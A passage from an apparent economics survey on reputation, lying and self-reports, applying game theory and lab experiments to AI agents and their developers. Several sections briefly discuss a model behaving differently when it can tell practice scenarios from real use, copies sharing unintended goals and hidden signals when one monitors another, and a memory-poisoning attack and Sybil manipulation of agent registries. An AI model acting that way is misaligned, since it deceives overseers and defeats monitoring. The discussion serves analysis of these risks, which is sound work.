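Players 2 to 5 each appear on four lists and player 1 on none. If player 1 denies the deviation, it appears only on its own list, so the community still identifies it. Player 1 therefore loses nothing by confessing. If player 1 confesses but player 2 covers for it, player 1 again appears on only one list, and the community identifies it despite player 2's lie. If both lied, player 1 would appear on two lists and escape.

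The harder case is a player with only one neighbour. Suppose four players stand in a line, and player 2 accuses player 1, who is at the end and claims to be innocent. Players 3 and 4 cannot tell whether player 1 deviated or player 2 is lying. Laclau's strategies punish both for a fixed number of periods. The two receive the same punishment even if player 1 confesses and player 2 confirms it, so player 2 can't avoid punishment by choosing what to report.

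This rule deters slander but harms honest witnesses. After a real deviation, player 2 expects punishment whatever it reports, because player 1 will confess. Player 1, in turn, expects player 2 to report the deviation. If both stayed silent, each would appear on two lists and neither would be punished. The equilibrium survives only because neither player can achieve this alone, so it offers little protection against partners who coordinate their reports.

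Confessing is also only weakly optimal, since a deviator who expects punishment anyway loses nothing by denying its guilt. Laclau shows how to make confession strictly better. After each punishment, players who were not its targets receive a bonus for taking part, and a deviator who confessed can receive half as much. The bonus for confessing has to be smaller because otherwise players who would lose by punishing others might prefer to deviate and confess.

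With these strategies, patient players can achieve any feasible payoffs above their punishment levels, provided that no two players have the same neighbours, not counting each other. If two players do, nobody else can tell their deviations apart, and Laclau constructs a game in which the result fails. Adding links to a network can therefore make the result fail. If all players are neighbours, they all notice each deviation but may be unable to tell who deviated.

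*A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) presents a related model, in which players see their neighbours' moves directly but can talk only to those neighbours. Neither model covers strangers who meet at random. There, a partner is usually the only witness, so the rule that punishes both parties would apply to almost every accusation.

### When a reporter has no reason to lie

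Reports in these models tend to be honest when the reporter's own future doesn't depend on what it reports. Sugaya and Wolitzky designed their exact blacklist equilibrium to have this property. In Ali and Miller's construction, forgiveness has a similar effect because it lets innocent players keep working at the same level whatever Bob reveals, so he loses nothing by telling the truth about Ann.

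The other condition is that a second source would expose a lie. The medieval judge investigates complaints, and Laclau's deviators confess because their neighbours have noticed the deviation. This condition is easier to meet for past conduct than for private facts, which usually lack a second witness. The sources must also be independent, so two partners with a shared interest in silence don't meet it.

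An agent that keeps its own record usually meets neither condition, because the record determines how future partners will treat the agent and nobody checks what it leaves out. Pei's theorem on editable records shows how damaging such omissions can be. In his model, new players replace some of the existing ones after each period. Partners see a player's edited record but not how long the player has been in the game.

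First suppose that players can erase entries but cannot invent them. A player can always cheat today, erase the result and meet tomorrow's partner with an unchanged record, so its prospects never get worse. It will cooperate only if cooperating improves them enough to outweigh today's sacrifice, but they can improve only up to a limit.

For example, in the prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 1, no player can earn more than 2 per period. If δ is 0.9, the future is worth at most 20, and each act of cooperation must add at least 1/0.9, or about 1.1, to its value. A player therefore cooperates at most about 18 times on average, which is less than 2% of its life if it expects to stay for 1,000 periods. Longer lives don't help, because the number of cooperative acts stays roughly the same.

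The reverse argument applies when players can add entries but cannot erase them, as when a seller buys fabricated ratings. A player can create now any record it could have later, so its prospects never improve. A bad entry must reduce those prospects to deter cheating. If the record is noisy, cooperative players sometimes receive bad entries too, and their prospects eventually fall so low that the threat of a further loss no longer deters them. Pei notes that this reasoning depends on noise. If records showed every defection without error, players could refuse to cooperate with anyone who had a defection on record, and invented praise would make no difference.

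Some cooperation can return when players' lives are neither too short nor too long. In Pei's example with erasable records, "juniors" have never cooperated and "seniors" have cooperated at least once. Seniors defect against everyone. Juniors always cooperate with seniors, and sometimes with each other, to become seniors themselves. This breaks down if players live too long, because most of them are then seniors and there are too few juniors to exploit.

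The juniors must be willing to cooperate with partners who will certainly defect. This is easier if g is greater than l, meaning that a player loses less by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator. As noted earlier, this is probably true of lying. In Heller and Mohlin's model, where players cannot edit their records, having g greater than l made cooperation impossible. When players can erase records, it makes some cooperation possible, while Pei shows that if l is greater than g, there is no cooperation in any equilibrium that is robust to small private differences in payoffs. These conclusions are reversed if players can only add entries to noisy records.

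If self-reports followed the junior–senior arrangement, newcomers would tell the truth to established agents, who would lie to everyone. A more promising remedy is to make omissions visible. Pei's draft assumes that a record looks the same whether a player had no meeting or had one that left no entry. His example is Yelp, which shows a restaurant's ratings but not how many people have eaten there. If a platform also published a count of each agent's meetings that the agent could not alter, partners could see how many entries were missing. This would work for much the same reason as Ali and Miller's public meeting times. The count would be less useful if many partners never left a rating, because an honest agent's record would then have gaps too.

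## Theory: copies of one model and the developer behind them

A record can constrain an agent's behaviour only if others know which agent it belongs to, and for AI agents this is often unclear. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection and also consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, investigators trace unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network to the household. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

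The reputation could belong to any of the following.

| Bearer | How long it lasts | Who loses from a bad record |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | One conversation or task | Usually nobody, once the task ends |
| Deployed agent | As long as someone runs it under the same name | The business or person running it |
| Weights | Until the developer replaces the version | Everyone who runs a copy |
| Developer | Across many versions | The company's owners and staff |

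*Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes several senses that people tend to confuse. Two outputs may come from the same weights, from processes that share a store of memories, or from processes that training rewards for the same outcome. One of these can hold without the others. Two copies of one model may argue opposite sides of a debate, each rewarded for beating the other, while a developer could reward models from two companies as if they were a single player. Shared weights make one copy's past behaviour evidence about another's future behaviour, and a shared memory lets copies honour each other's promises. But neither gives a copy a reason to care what happens to the others, which depends on shared rewards.

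### The weights as a common type

The weights shared by copies of a model are close to a persistent type. Each instance may have new private information, such as the urgency of its user's task, and may disappear after one conversation. But its tendency to report that information truthfully comes largely from the weights, which stay the same until the next version. The model can therefore have a persistent type even if its instances do not. People who have never dealt with a particular copy can learn about it from others' dealings with other copies.

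How fast people learn whether a model is truthful depends on how alike its copies behave. Suppose people believe there is a 1% chance that a model always tells the truth, and that otherwise each copy independently lies half the time. Ten truthful reports from ten copies raise the probability that the model is always truthful to 91%, even if all ten arrive in the same period. Suppose instead that an untruthful model's copies either all lie or all tell the truth in a given period, with equal chances. Ten truthful reports from one period then give no more evidence than one, and the probability rises only to 2%.

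The weights also leave much of an agent's behavior undetermined. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, point out that most products in a 2025 index of AI agents ran on just three families of models and differed in their configuration (instructions, tools and memory). They also cite a finding that assigning a model a persona can make its output up to six times as toxic. A reputation attached to the weights therefore averages over many deployments, and each new version weakens it, as an unnoticed replacement weakens a firm's reputation.

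### One record for a hundred copies

Suppose that 100 copies each make one report per period and share one record, so that a single recorded lie ends trust in all of them. As in the baseline, a lie gains 2, trust is worth 1 per period to each copy, and δ is 0.9, but the detection probability q is now only 0.02. A copy that counts only its own future loses 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 by lying, so it lies. An owner who receives the earnings of all K copies compares the same gain with a loss K times as large, so honesty pays if

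δqKv/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

With 100 copies the loss is 18, and the owner prefers honesty.

An owner is more likely to set one policy for all the copies than to choose a single lie. If all 100 copies lie in one period, they gain 200, but the chance that at least one lie goes on record is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, and the expected loss is about 780. With these numbers, any owner of 13 or more copies does better by keeping them all honest. Having many copies makes up for weak detection because each copy that lies adds another chance of discovery.

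The result depends on who owns the copies. A business that runs five of the 100 copies receives the whole gain of 2 from its own lie but bears only 5% of the damage. Its average loss is 0.9, so it prefers to lie. If the other 95 copies are already lying, the record will probably be ruined anyway, and the business's average loss from one more lie falls to about 0.02. A developer that takes the same percentage of every copy's earnings, including the gains from lies, weighs the gain of 2 against the full average loss of 18, as a sole owner would, and so prefers to tell the truth.

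### False alarms in large numbers

With a shared record, a mistake about one copy also harms the others. Suppose that each honest report has a 1% chance of being recorded as a lie. If one recorded lie condemns every copy, 100 honest copies have only a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of avoiding condemnation each period. Their good standing lasts less than two periods on average, so it is worth little. An actual lie also adds little to the risk of condemnation, because false alarms will probably ruin the record anyway. The owner's expected loss from a lie therefore falls from 18 to about 0.5, and the owner gains by lying.

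The community could instead condemn the copies only when the number of bad entries in a period reaches a threshold. In this example, with 100 copies, a single period provides too little evidence for any threshold to deter lying. Condemning the copies at four or more bad entries spares honest copies in 98% of periods, but when all the copies lie, it catches them in only 14%.

With 1,000 copies, condemning them at 16 or more entries deters lying. This rule condemns honest copies in about 5% of periods and copies that all lie in about 84%. Having only some of the copies lie is also unprofitable, because each lie loses the owner slightly more than the 2 it gains.

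This calculation assumes that false alarms occur independently across copies. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent may make correlated mistakes, which do not average out. If the 1,000 honest copies fell into groups of 20 and every member of a group triggered the same false alarm, a false alarm in one group would be enough to reach the threshold. The community would then condemn honest copies in about 40% of periods. It would do better to count similar errors as one.

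### Instances that have no future

An instance that ends with its conversation has nothing to lose afterwards. Its discount factor is effectively zero, so even the certainty of being caught would not deter it. Reputation can affect what it says only through someone who has a future and can shape its behaviour, usually the developer.

The developer can have a strong motive to make its copies honest. In the example without false alarms, 100 honest copies are worth 1,000 in total, while 100 copies that always lie are worth about 340 before someone records a lie and trust ends. The developer would therefore spend up to about 660 on training that made them honest. For a single agent with the same detection probability, constant lying is worth more than honesty, at 25 compared with 10.

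Lies are also easier to detect in training than in the market. A developer that writes a practice scenario decides whether the task in it is urgent, so it can recognise every lie. A penalty just above 2 is then enough to outweigh the gain from lying, whereas at the market's 2% detection rate the penalty would have to exceed 100.

The developer must deliberately build this penalty into the reward. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others, and *Different senses* notes that actions in different episodes do not share rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore gives a copy no reason to avoid lies that hurt other copies' business.

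A model that is honest in practice scenarios might not be honest in real dealings, because it can behave differently if it can tell the two apart. Hadfield and Koh add that designers cannot be sure what their agents are optimising. A developer with every reason to produce honest copies may therefore still fail to produce them.

### Names that outlive their owners

Economists have studied a similar problem in firms, whose owners and employees come and go. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, treats a firm as able to have a reputation separate from the people in it. In the model, a seller who trades for only one period can buy a name at the start and sell it at the end. Buyers trust a seller whose name nobody has abused, so a seller who cheats makes the name worthless before selling it.

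The baseline numbers show why this works. If bidders pay the full value of a clean name, its price p satisfies p = v + δp. With v = 1 and δ = 0.9, the price is 10. A seller can therefore expect to resell the name next period for 10, which is worth 9 today. A recorded lie forfeits that 9, as it would for an agent that lived forever. The same reasoning applies to a developer that hopes to sell its next version under the current name, but not to an instance that can neither own a name nor spend the proceeds.

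Kreps also compares a firm's culture to a convention from which employees learn what others expect of them. A developer's published rules for its model could serve a similar purpose, since partners need to know what counts as a breach.

Names can also pass to less trustworthy owners. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, shows that if customers cannot see changes of ownership, names will always be traded, but there is no equilibrium in which only competent firms buy good names. If only competent firms bought them, customers would pay every holder of a good name as if it were competent, and incompetent firms would want one too. An operator that keeps an agent's name while secretly switching to a cheaper model also takes advantage of customers' inability to see the change.

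A respected name can keep its value even when customers see it change owners. *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) describes equilibria in which customers continue to trust such a name after the sale, and competent firms can set themselves apart by buying one.

### Reputations that many agents share

When several businesses run agents under one model's name, each can damage a reputation that the others depend on. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, studies groups in which outsiders see each member's past only imperfectly and so also judge members by the group's behaviour. Members would have no reason to protect the group's name if outsiders saw nothing of their individual pasts, and the name would be irrelevant if outsiders saw everything.

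Tirole's model does have persistent types. Some agents are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists. Suppose these groups make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population. One agent in ten leaves each period, and a newcomer replaces it. A partner learns of an agent's past cheating 30% of the time. If the partner knows of no offence, it trusts the agent when the agent is more likely than not to be honest. An agent gains 10 per period from being trusted rather than distrusted, and 2 from cheating. The discount factor, including the chance of leaving, is 0.81.

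There are two equilibria with these numbers. If opportunists are honest, an agent with no known offence is honest with probability 76%, so partners trust it. An opportunist who began to cheat would gain 2 per period and lose 0.81 × 0.3 × 10, or about 2.4. If opportunists all cheat, that probability falls to 26%. Partners then distrust everyone, and opportunists have no reason to be honest.

A single bad period can move the group permanently from the first equilibrium to the second. Suppose an unusual temptation leads every opportunist to cheat once. In Tirole's model, they then have less to lose and continue to cheat. Even if every newcomer were honest, partners would not trust unknown agents again until the sixth period. A new opportunist can gain about 6.9 by cheating during the five periods of distrust, and risks losing at most 5.5 in gains from being trusted later. New opportunists therefore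 cheat too, and so do later ones, long after the original offenders have left.

Tirole remarks that a firm in this position may have to dismiss its whole workforce to recover. In his model, newcomers inherit suspicion because nobody can tell how long they have been there. A developer can replace every copy of an AI model at much lower cost, but this helps only if outsiders can see that the old copies are gone.

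Tirole also considers firms whose customers see only the average quality of their output. Such a firm dismisses workers it catches doing poor work. Workers fear dismissal because customers pay a reputable firm more and the workers share the proceeds. A firm with a bad name has less to share, so the threat is weaker. A developer could likewise cut off businesses whose agents lie. The business with five copies would then risk losing access to the model, which might deter it even when its small share of the common damage does not.

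### Holding every copy responsible

When a medieval villager defaulted on a loan, the lender's community could sometimes seize the property of any other member of the village. *Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (Deb 2008) uses the same idea to support cooperation between two communities whose members meet at random and cannot verify each other's names. A player who catches someone cheating punishes every member of the cheater's community, and no third party has to join in or hear about it.

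Players detect impostors through what Deb calls signatures. When two players meet for an agreed second time, each takes an action that depends on what happened at their previous meeting. They chose randomly at that meeting, so nobody else knows which action is correct, and an impostor may get it wrong. The injured player cannot tell who the impostor was, so it starts punishing all its opponents. Deb's strategies make players indifferent at these points between treating opponents well and badly, so they lose nothing by punishing. If players are patient enough, these strategies support any payoffs above the punishment level in almost any two-player game.

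Such a signature proves that a player remembers a past meeting, but not that it is the same agent. Copies that share a memory store could all produce it, while copies with separate memories could not, even though their weights are identical.

Collective punishment works better against copies with one owner than against villagers. Among strangers matched at random, a victim who retaliates alone poses little threat. But if every potential partner is a copy with the same owner and the victim distrusts them all, the owner loses 1 in every later period, or 9 in total. Honesty then requires q to be at least 0.22, as in the baseline. This holds for any number of copies and requires no shared record.

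The victim also has a better reason to carry out the threat. A single lie gives a listener little reason to distrust unrelated strangers, but if the agents all run on the same weights, a proven lie by one is evidence about all of them. Distrusting them all may then be the listener's best response, in which case the punishment no longer needs a convention to support it.

### When copies choose alike

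In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. This test is hard to apply when players have identical policies. If two copies of a model receive the same input, one set of weights determines both responses, so it makes little sense to ask what would happen if one copy lied and the other did not.

The difference matters even when every copy cares about its owner's total earnings. In the example of 100 copies without false alarms, if the other 99 are honest, one lie costs 18 and gains 2, so honesty by all is an equilibrium. But if the other 99 lie in every period, the model will soon lose its good standing whatever the last copy does. An extra lie then costs only about 0.8, less than the 2 it gains, so lying by all is also an equilibrium. No single copy can raise the total by becoming honest, although switching all of them would raise it from about 340 to 1,000. A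 developer that chooses one policy for every copy can make that switch.

Theorists can represent the copies as one player with imperfect recall, who acts several times without remembering earlier decisions. In the standard example, devised by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, an absent-minded driver faces two exits that look identical. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. A driver who plans ahead does best to drive on with probability 2/3 at each exit, which yields 4/3 on average.

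When the driver reaches an exit under this plan, the probability that it is the first exit is 0.6. If the driver uses that belief to choose a new probability of continuing at this exit and any later one, the answer is 1/3 instead of 2/3, although the driver already expected to reach an exit when making the plan. Hadfield and Koh describe such games as technically and philosophically difficult because it is unclear what players should believe about where they are, or what it means to act optimally.

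Training a model resembles making the plan, and each conversation resembles an exit. Honesty is easiest to sustain if the developer settles the policy during training and instances don't revise it. AI systems' imperfect memory across instances can also help developers check whether the systems pursue the goals their designers intended, because an agent that can't distinguish a test from real use has to follow the same rule in both. Hadfield and Koh mention work by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen on this kind of alignment screening.

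But copies do not always make the same choices. They usually have different instructions and information, developers often let them choose their words partly at random, and two copies may work for rival users. Experiments can test how closely their choices match and whether telling a model that it is facing a copy of itself changes its behaviour.

### Copies as witnesses

Correlated choice weakens cross-checking, which works only when other witnesses are honest and have independent evidence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a witness who judges such claims correctly 90% of the time confirms it. The probability that the claim is true rises to 90%. A second, independent witness of the same quality would raise it to about 99%. Copies that make the same errors as the first witness would add nothing, however many there were.

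Copies may also share a reason to lie. If they have a single record, an honest report against another copy hurts the reporter and its owner. *Different senses* suggests that models with a shared training history might have similar goals, including goals their developers never intended, and might agree on hidden signals more easily. Developers sometimes use one version of a model to monitor another, so this concern applies inside companies as well as between strangers.

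Using different models does not guarantee independent reports if the agents talk to each other first. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues ran more than 2,500 conversations between AI agents and found that some agents abandoned their assigned roles and mirrored their partners. An agent that vouches for another after a long conversation may only be repeating what the other agent said.

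One party can also invent witnesses, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Hu and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman that no useful reputation score can resist such attacks if it is symmetric, meaning that it depends only on the pattern of ratings. Enough false identities can reproduce the pattern around any well-regarded agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports widespread manipulation of this kind in a public registry of AI agents. Counting all copies with one owner as a single witness would help, but it requires knowing who owns them.

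### Is reputation the wrong tool?

Hu and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion, that reputation is structurally inapplicable to agents built on language models. They argue that reputation requires an identity that persists and is hard to replace, conduct that past behaviour predicts, and an agent that finds sanctions painful enough to change. In their view, language-model agents meet none of these requirements. Operators can swap an agent's parts, a prompt can change its character, its memory can be detached, and copying it takes almost no effort. They compare rating such an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, because the score belongs to a name that different actors may share.

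They describe three ways an operator can exploit the gap: replacing the model behind a trusted name, abandoning a name with a bad record, or cloning a trusted agent and modifying the clone. Outsiders can exploit it too. One cited attack used ordinary queries to plant false memories in agents, with a success rate of 98%. An agent could therefore tell lies chosen by someone else, even if its owner had every reason to protect its reputation.

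The best reply is that the sanction can deter someone other than the agent. Record-based reputation requires only that a player lose future payoffs when its record worsens, and that player can be the developer or the business running the agent. In Kreps's model, for example, the sellers are short-lived and the names they trade cannot suffer from a sanction. The equilibrium can give whoever controls the agent a reason to keep it honest, even if the agent's conduct can't be predicted from its character.

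Hu and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They say corporate reputation works because the people behind a company can lose money, jobs or their freedom. They accept that today's operators can also bear consequences, but expect this to become less effective as agents delegate to other agents, and to fail for agents that no identifiable person controls. This objection is serious, but it concerns missing owners, not the structure of language models. A developer with shareholders and a brand already provides the human backing that they say makes corporate reputation work.

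Arbel and colleagues propose to supply an owner by law through an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that humans would own and AIs would run. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate, and courts could seize its assets. Since agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, the agents in charge would have a reason to avoid liability and to share control only with agents whose goals matched their own. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) adds that changes of ownership would go on a public record, which would address the hidden sales in Tadelis's model. The argument depends on agents pursuing lasting goals, and on competition eliminating badly run corporations before they do too much harm. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues more modestly that exclusion, legal liability and the cost of re-entry can give an agent some economic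 persistence without full identification.

Hu and colleagues would replace reputation with technical controls that constrain agents in advance and monitor them as they act. One control would link an agent's identity cryptographically to its exact configuration and reset its reputation after any change. They therefore seem to concede that a reputation can be meaningful while the configuration stays fixed, but they leave open which changes should count. If every new memory triggered a reset, an agent that remembered its meetings could never build a record.

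*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports a field study of 5,000 agents in which ratings on a common scale distinguished among them. This is some evidence that scores for such agents can track real differences, but a score can separate good agents from bad ones without making any of them more honest.

Monitoring can show that an agent used a forbidden tool or changed its configuration, but it cannot verify an agent's report that its user's task is urgent. A quota or a fee would still need a lasting record of what each agent had claimed, and a way to stop owners from escaping that record by starting another copy.

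## Laboratory experiments with people

Laboratory experiments can test whether people report as truthfully as the theorems allow. The researchers give participants their private information, so they can identify every lie.

### Lies with different chances of detection

*The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2019) describes the experiment closest to the problem of self-reports. Its 579 participants were mainly students in Lyon. A manager privately sees three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and reports a number of stars to an investor. The investor decides whether to invest 100 tokens, and then the computer shows both players one of the three cards, chosen at random. An investor who invested gets 300 tokens if the card shows a star and 30 if it is blank, while one who did not invest keeps the 100. The manager gets 230 if the investor invests and 30 otherwise,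 whatever the card shows.

As with the claim of urgency, the speaker always wants the same response. Investing without any information returns 165 tokens on average, so in theory a risk-neutral investor always invests and the announcements don't matter. Real investors were more cautious. When a truthful computer reported exactly one star, only about one in ten invested, although investing would have earned them 120 tokens on average.

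The probability q that the revealed card exposes a lie depends on the lie. A manager who claims three stars is certain to be caught if he has none, and is caught with probability 2/3 if he has one and 1/3 if he has two. A claim of two stars is consistent with either a star or a blank, so a manager with one star or none can make it without risk of immediate exposure. An honest announcement never conflicts with the card, so the false alarm rate e is zero.

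In one treatment, 84 participants met a randomly chosen partner in each of 27 periods. In another, 78 participants kept the same partner throughout. "Reputation" in Tergiman and Villeval (2021), a later version of the paper, refers to this fixed pairing. The table covers managers who lied at least once and shows how often they told each kind of lie when their cards allowed it.

| Lie | q | Random partners | Fixed partners |
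|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming three stars with none | 1 | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| Claiming three stars with one | 2/3 | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| Claiming three stars with two | 1/3 | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| Deniable lies | 0 | 52.1% | 46.7% |

Reputation almost eliminated the lies that were likely to be detected and had no clear effect on deniable ones. This fits the baseline condition, in which no amount of patience deters a lie when q equals e. The result also shows that managers cared more about detection than about the size of a lie. Claiming three stars when they had one and claiming two when they had none both overstate the truth by two, but only the first lie nearly disappeared.

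When partners were fixed, investors invested in 16% of periods after a detected lie, compared with 63% after a blank card that exposed no lie. When partners were random, the figures were 54% and 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. Investors therefore did little to punish one manager for another's lie.

In the experiment by Tergiman and Villeval, detectable lies gave way mostly to the truth when partners were fixed. Among managers with no stars, claims of three, which are detectable lies, fell from 25% with random partners to 1% with fixed ones. Truthful announcements rose from 30% to 57%, while deniable lies fell only from 45% to 42%. The pattern for managers with one star is similar. These figures suggest a more favourable reading than Tergiman and Villeval's conclusion that people replace detectable lies with deniable ones and so just hide their lies better. Some individuals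 may still have switched to deniable lies while others gave them up.

Deniable lies were still very common. Of the managers who lied at all, 47% of those with fixed partners told only deniable lies and announced three stars whenever they had them, compared with 9% of those with random partners. Tergiman and Villeval find that this strategy earned managers more than other strategies did when partners were fixed. The size of the advantage is uncertain because some of the average earnings they list for managers exceed 230 tokens, the most a manager could earn in a period.

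Investors could have caught many of these managers by counting their claims. An honest manager announces two or three stars half the time, but managers with fixed partners did so 72% of the time, or about 19 times in 27 periods. Honest announcements would produce 19 or more such claims less than 3% of the time. Yet Tergiman and Villeval tested whether investors responded to how far a manager's announcements departed from the expected pattern and found no significant effect. Investors did grow more wary of two-star claims over time. People may therefore need an explicit quota, since they did not devise one themselves even with a fixed partner and a screen listing all past announcements.

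### Better reporting without better outcomes

Reputation reduced the share of untrue announcements from 50% to 31%, but investors earned about the same with fixed partners (155 tokens) as with random ones (152). They would have averaged about 165 if they had known the truth. In a further treatment with 72 participants and no announcements, investors earned 137, so even unreliable announcements were useful to them.

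One reason for the lack of improvement is that an investor with a single partner could punish a liar only by giving up the investment. The earlier version of the paper also includes treatments in which each investor chose between two managers. When an investor and the same two managers stayed together, investors who had caught one manager lying moved to the other 53% of the time and returned to the liar only 10% of the time. Investors in these fixed groups earned 180 tokens on average, while those who met two new managers every period earned only 151, so the larger choice of projects doesn't explain the gain. But competition did not reduce deniable lies, and investors would have earned about 201 tokens if they had known the truth.

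In theory, managers who compete for the same investor can sustain honesty for a while if enough periods remain. Tergiman and Villeval therefore ran another version, with 111 participants, in which the game had no fixed end. From the 20th period on, the game had a 0.85 probability of continuing after each period. Although truthful reporting could be an equilibrium in this version, about 90% of managers still lied at least once, much as before.

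These results come from small, stable groups, so they do not show how managers would behave if they met strangers who could see the managers' past announcements and the cards that followed.

### Whether people bother to report

Among strangers, reputation depends on people passing on what they have seen. Kamei and Nesterov (2020), in *Endogenous Monitoring through Gossiping in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tested how willing 360 students at the University of York were to do this. Participants formed groups of eight and met random, anonymous partners within their group. If both partners cooperated, each earned 25 points, and if both defected, each earned 10. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 and the cooperator earned 5. In the notation used earlier, g and l are both 1/3. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.95, and participants played up to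 six games in newly formed groups.

Kamei and Nesterov calculate that fear of contagion, in which each victim of a defection starts defecting too, would deter a first defection at any continuation probability above 0.574. But above 0.84, a victim would rather keep cooperating for a time to slow the collapse, so contagion is not an equilibrium in their experiment. In the treatment without reports, participants cooperated in 35% of their choices, and cooperation declined from one game to the next.

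In the other four treatments, participants could report what their partner had just done. Reporting was either free or cost one point, worth two-thirds of a penny. The report reached either only the partner's next opponent or, through a stored record, all the partner's later opponents in that game.

| Treatment | Share of partners reported | Cooperation, all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting | – | 35.2% |
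| Free, next opponent only | 71.7% | 49.7% |
| Free, stored | 77.5% | 58.2% |
| One point, next opponent only | 20.7% | No significant gain |
| One point, stored | 28.4% | Significantly above no reporting |

The charge was only a fifteenth of what each player gained in a round when both cooperated instead of both defecting, but it reduced reporting by about 50 percentage points. Equilibria in which players report truthfully only because they are indifferent are therefore fragile in practice.

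Keeping reports permanently made up for much of the drop in reporting. When reporting cost a point and the record was permanent, 66% of participants cooperated in the first round, compared with 72% when reporting was free and 47% without reporting. Each report could inform several later opponents, so a few reports had more effect. Participants needed time to learn this, and cooperation in this treatment was significantly higher than without reporting only in the second half of the experiment.

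When reports were stored, cooperators paid to report 56% of the partners who defected against them and 39% of those who cooperated. Defectors reported fewer than one in five partners, whether the partner had defected or cooperated. The resulting record contains more complaints than a random sample of meetings would, although cooperators gradually learned to report cooperation too.

The experiment's main limitation is that participants could not lie, because the software passed on only true reports. They also always saw what their partner had done, whereas many false self-reports go undetected.

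### Whether the reports are true

In Peters and Fonseca's *Truth, Lies and Gossip*, 320 participants recruited at the University of Queensland played 20 rounds in groups of 16, half as investors and half as agents. An investor could send an agent up to 10 tokens, which the experimenters tripled, and the agent decided how many to return. The investor then had to tell the agent's next investor how many tokens each of them had sent, but was free to lie. Pairs changed every round, so investors never gained directly from how the next investor treated the agent.

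In half of the groups, the investors were split into two teams, and each member of the team that earned more won a bonus of 5 Australian dollars. Investors in these groups lied in 43% of their messages to rivals and 20% of those to teammates. In the groups without competition, where investors had no material reason to lie, about one message in five was still false.

In 166 messages, investors who had sent an agent no tokens claimed to have sent some, about eight on average, and to have received none back. This happened in about a fifth of the rounds in which investors avoided their agent. Many had avoided the agent because of an unfavourable message from someone else, so they may have been repeating a bad reputation as if it were their own experience.

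Listeners partly allowed for the speaker's motives. Without competition, the next investor sent about 5.2 more tokens when told that an agent had returned half of the tokens than when told that the agent had returned none. With competition, the difference was 3.4 tokens if the message came from a teammate and 1.7 if it came from a rival.

Even so, agents returned about the same share of tokens with competition (34%) as without it (37%), and investors' overall trust did not differ significantly either. Peters and Fonseca suggest that gossip can remain effective despite a good deal of lying. But they did not tell agents about the investors' competition or show them the messages. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, gossip produced less cooperation when participants knew that messages were likely to describe the wrong person. Agents might therefore have returned less if they had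 realised how unreliable the gossip was.

Some lies strengthened the link between conduct and reward. In groups without competition, when investors exaggerated by calling a good agent better or a bad agent worse than it was, the next investor's trust followed the agent's real behaviour more closely than after a true message. Lies that reversed the truth broke the link. Peters and Fonseca note that participants said they exaggerated to help the next investor or to give the agent what it deserved. Self-reports are less likely to have this benefit, since an agent that exaggerates its own urgency does so in its own favour.

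### Groups that share a reputation

In *Sustaining Group Reputation*, Kimbrough and Rubin (2015) studied a collective reputation like the one in Tirole's model. In their trust game, participants repeatedly met new partners and knew only which group each partner came from. The treatments varied whether group members shared information about their transactions and whether they could punish one another.

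When information was shared, a group's good behaviour led to larger gains from trade later on, and bad behaviour led to smaller ones. This is a milder form of the trap in Tirole's model, where one bad period can leave a group permanently distrusted. Kimbrough and Rubin find that the mere threat of punishment within the group was enough to discourage bad behaviour.

The result suggests that discipline within a group can partly replace pressure from outsiders, who cannot tell which member cheated them. But it concerns how people treated their partners, so it provides little evidence about private claims.

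### Honesty without any reputation

These experiments need a baseline, because many people tell the truth even when nobody could catch them lying. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical study, participants roll a die in private, report the number, and receive more money for some numbers than for others. Researchers can compare the reports with what fair dice would produce, but they can't identify individual liars.

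Abeler and colleagues find that participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by always reporting the most profitable number, as a self-interested player would. If each point on the die were worth one dollar, honest reports would earn $3.50 on average, constant lying would earn $6, and participants would earn about $4.10. The result held when researchers raised the stakes 500-fold and when participants reported up to 50 times.

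Lying was much more common in the investment game, which Tergiman and Villeval deliberately designed to make lying profitable. They conclude that preferences for honesty play only a minimal role in markets, which seems too strong. With random partners, managers who had no stars admitted it 30% of the time, although no investor invested after that announcement. A claim of two stars attracted investment 65% of the time, so telling the truth cost these managers about 130 tokens on average.

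A truthful report in a repeated game is therefore weak evidence that reputation works. Only the difference between otherwise similar treatments can show reputation's effect. Among managers with no stars, for example, keeping the same partner can account for only about half of the truthful announcements.

### Why the laboratory cannot remove types

Experiments with people never fully meet the condition that agents have no persistent types, because participants have lasting dispositions and know that others do too. A partner's record is therefore evidence of character as well as a basis for reward or punishment. Even a clear difference between treatments does not show which of these two kinds of reputation produced it.

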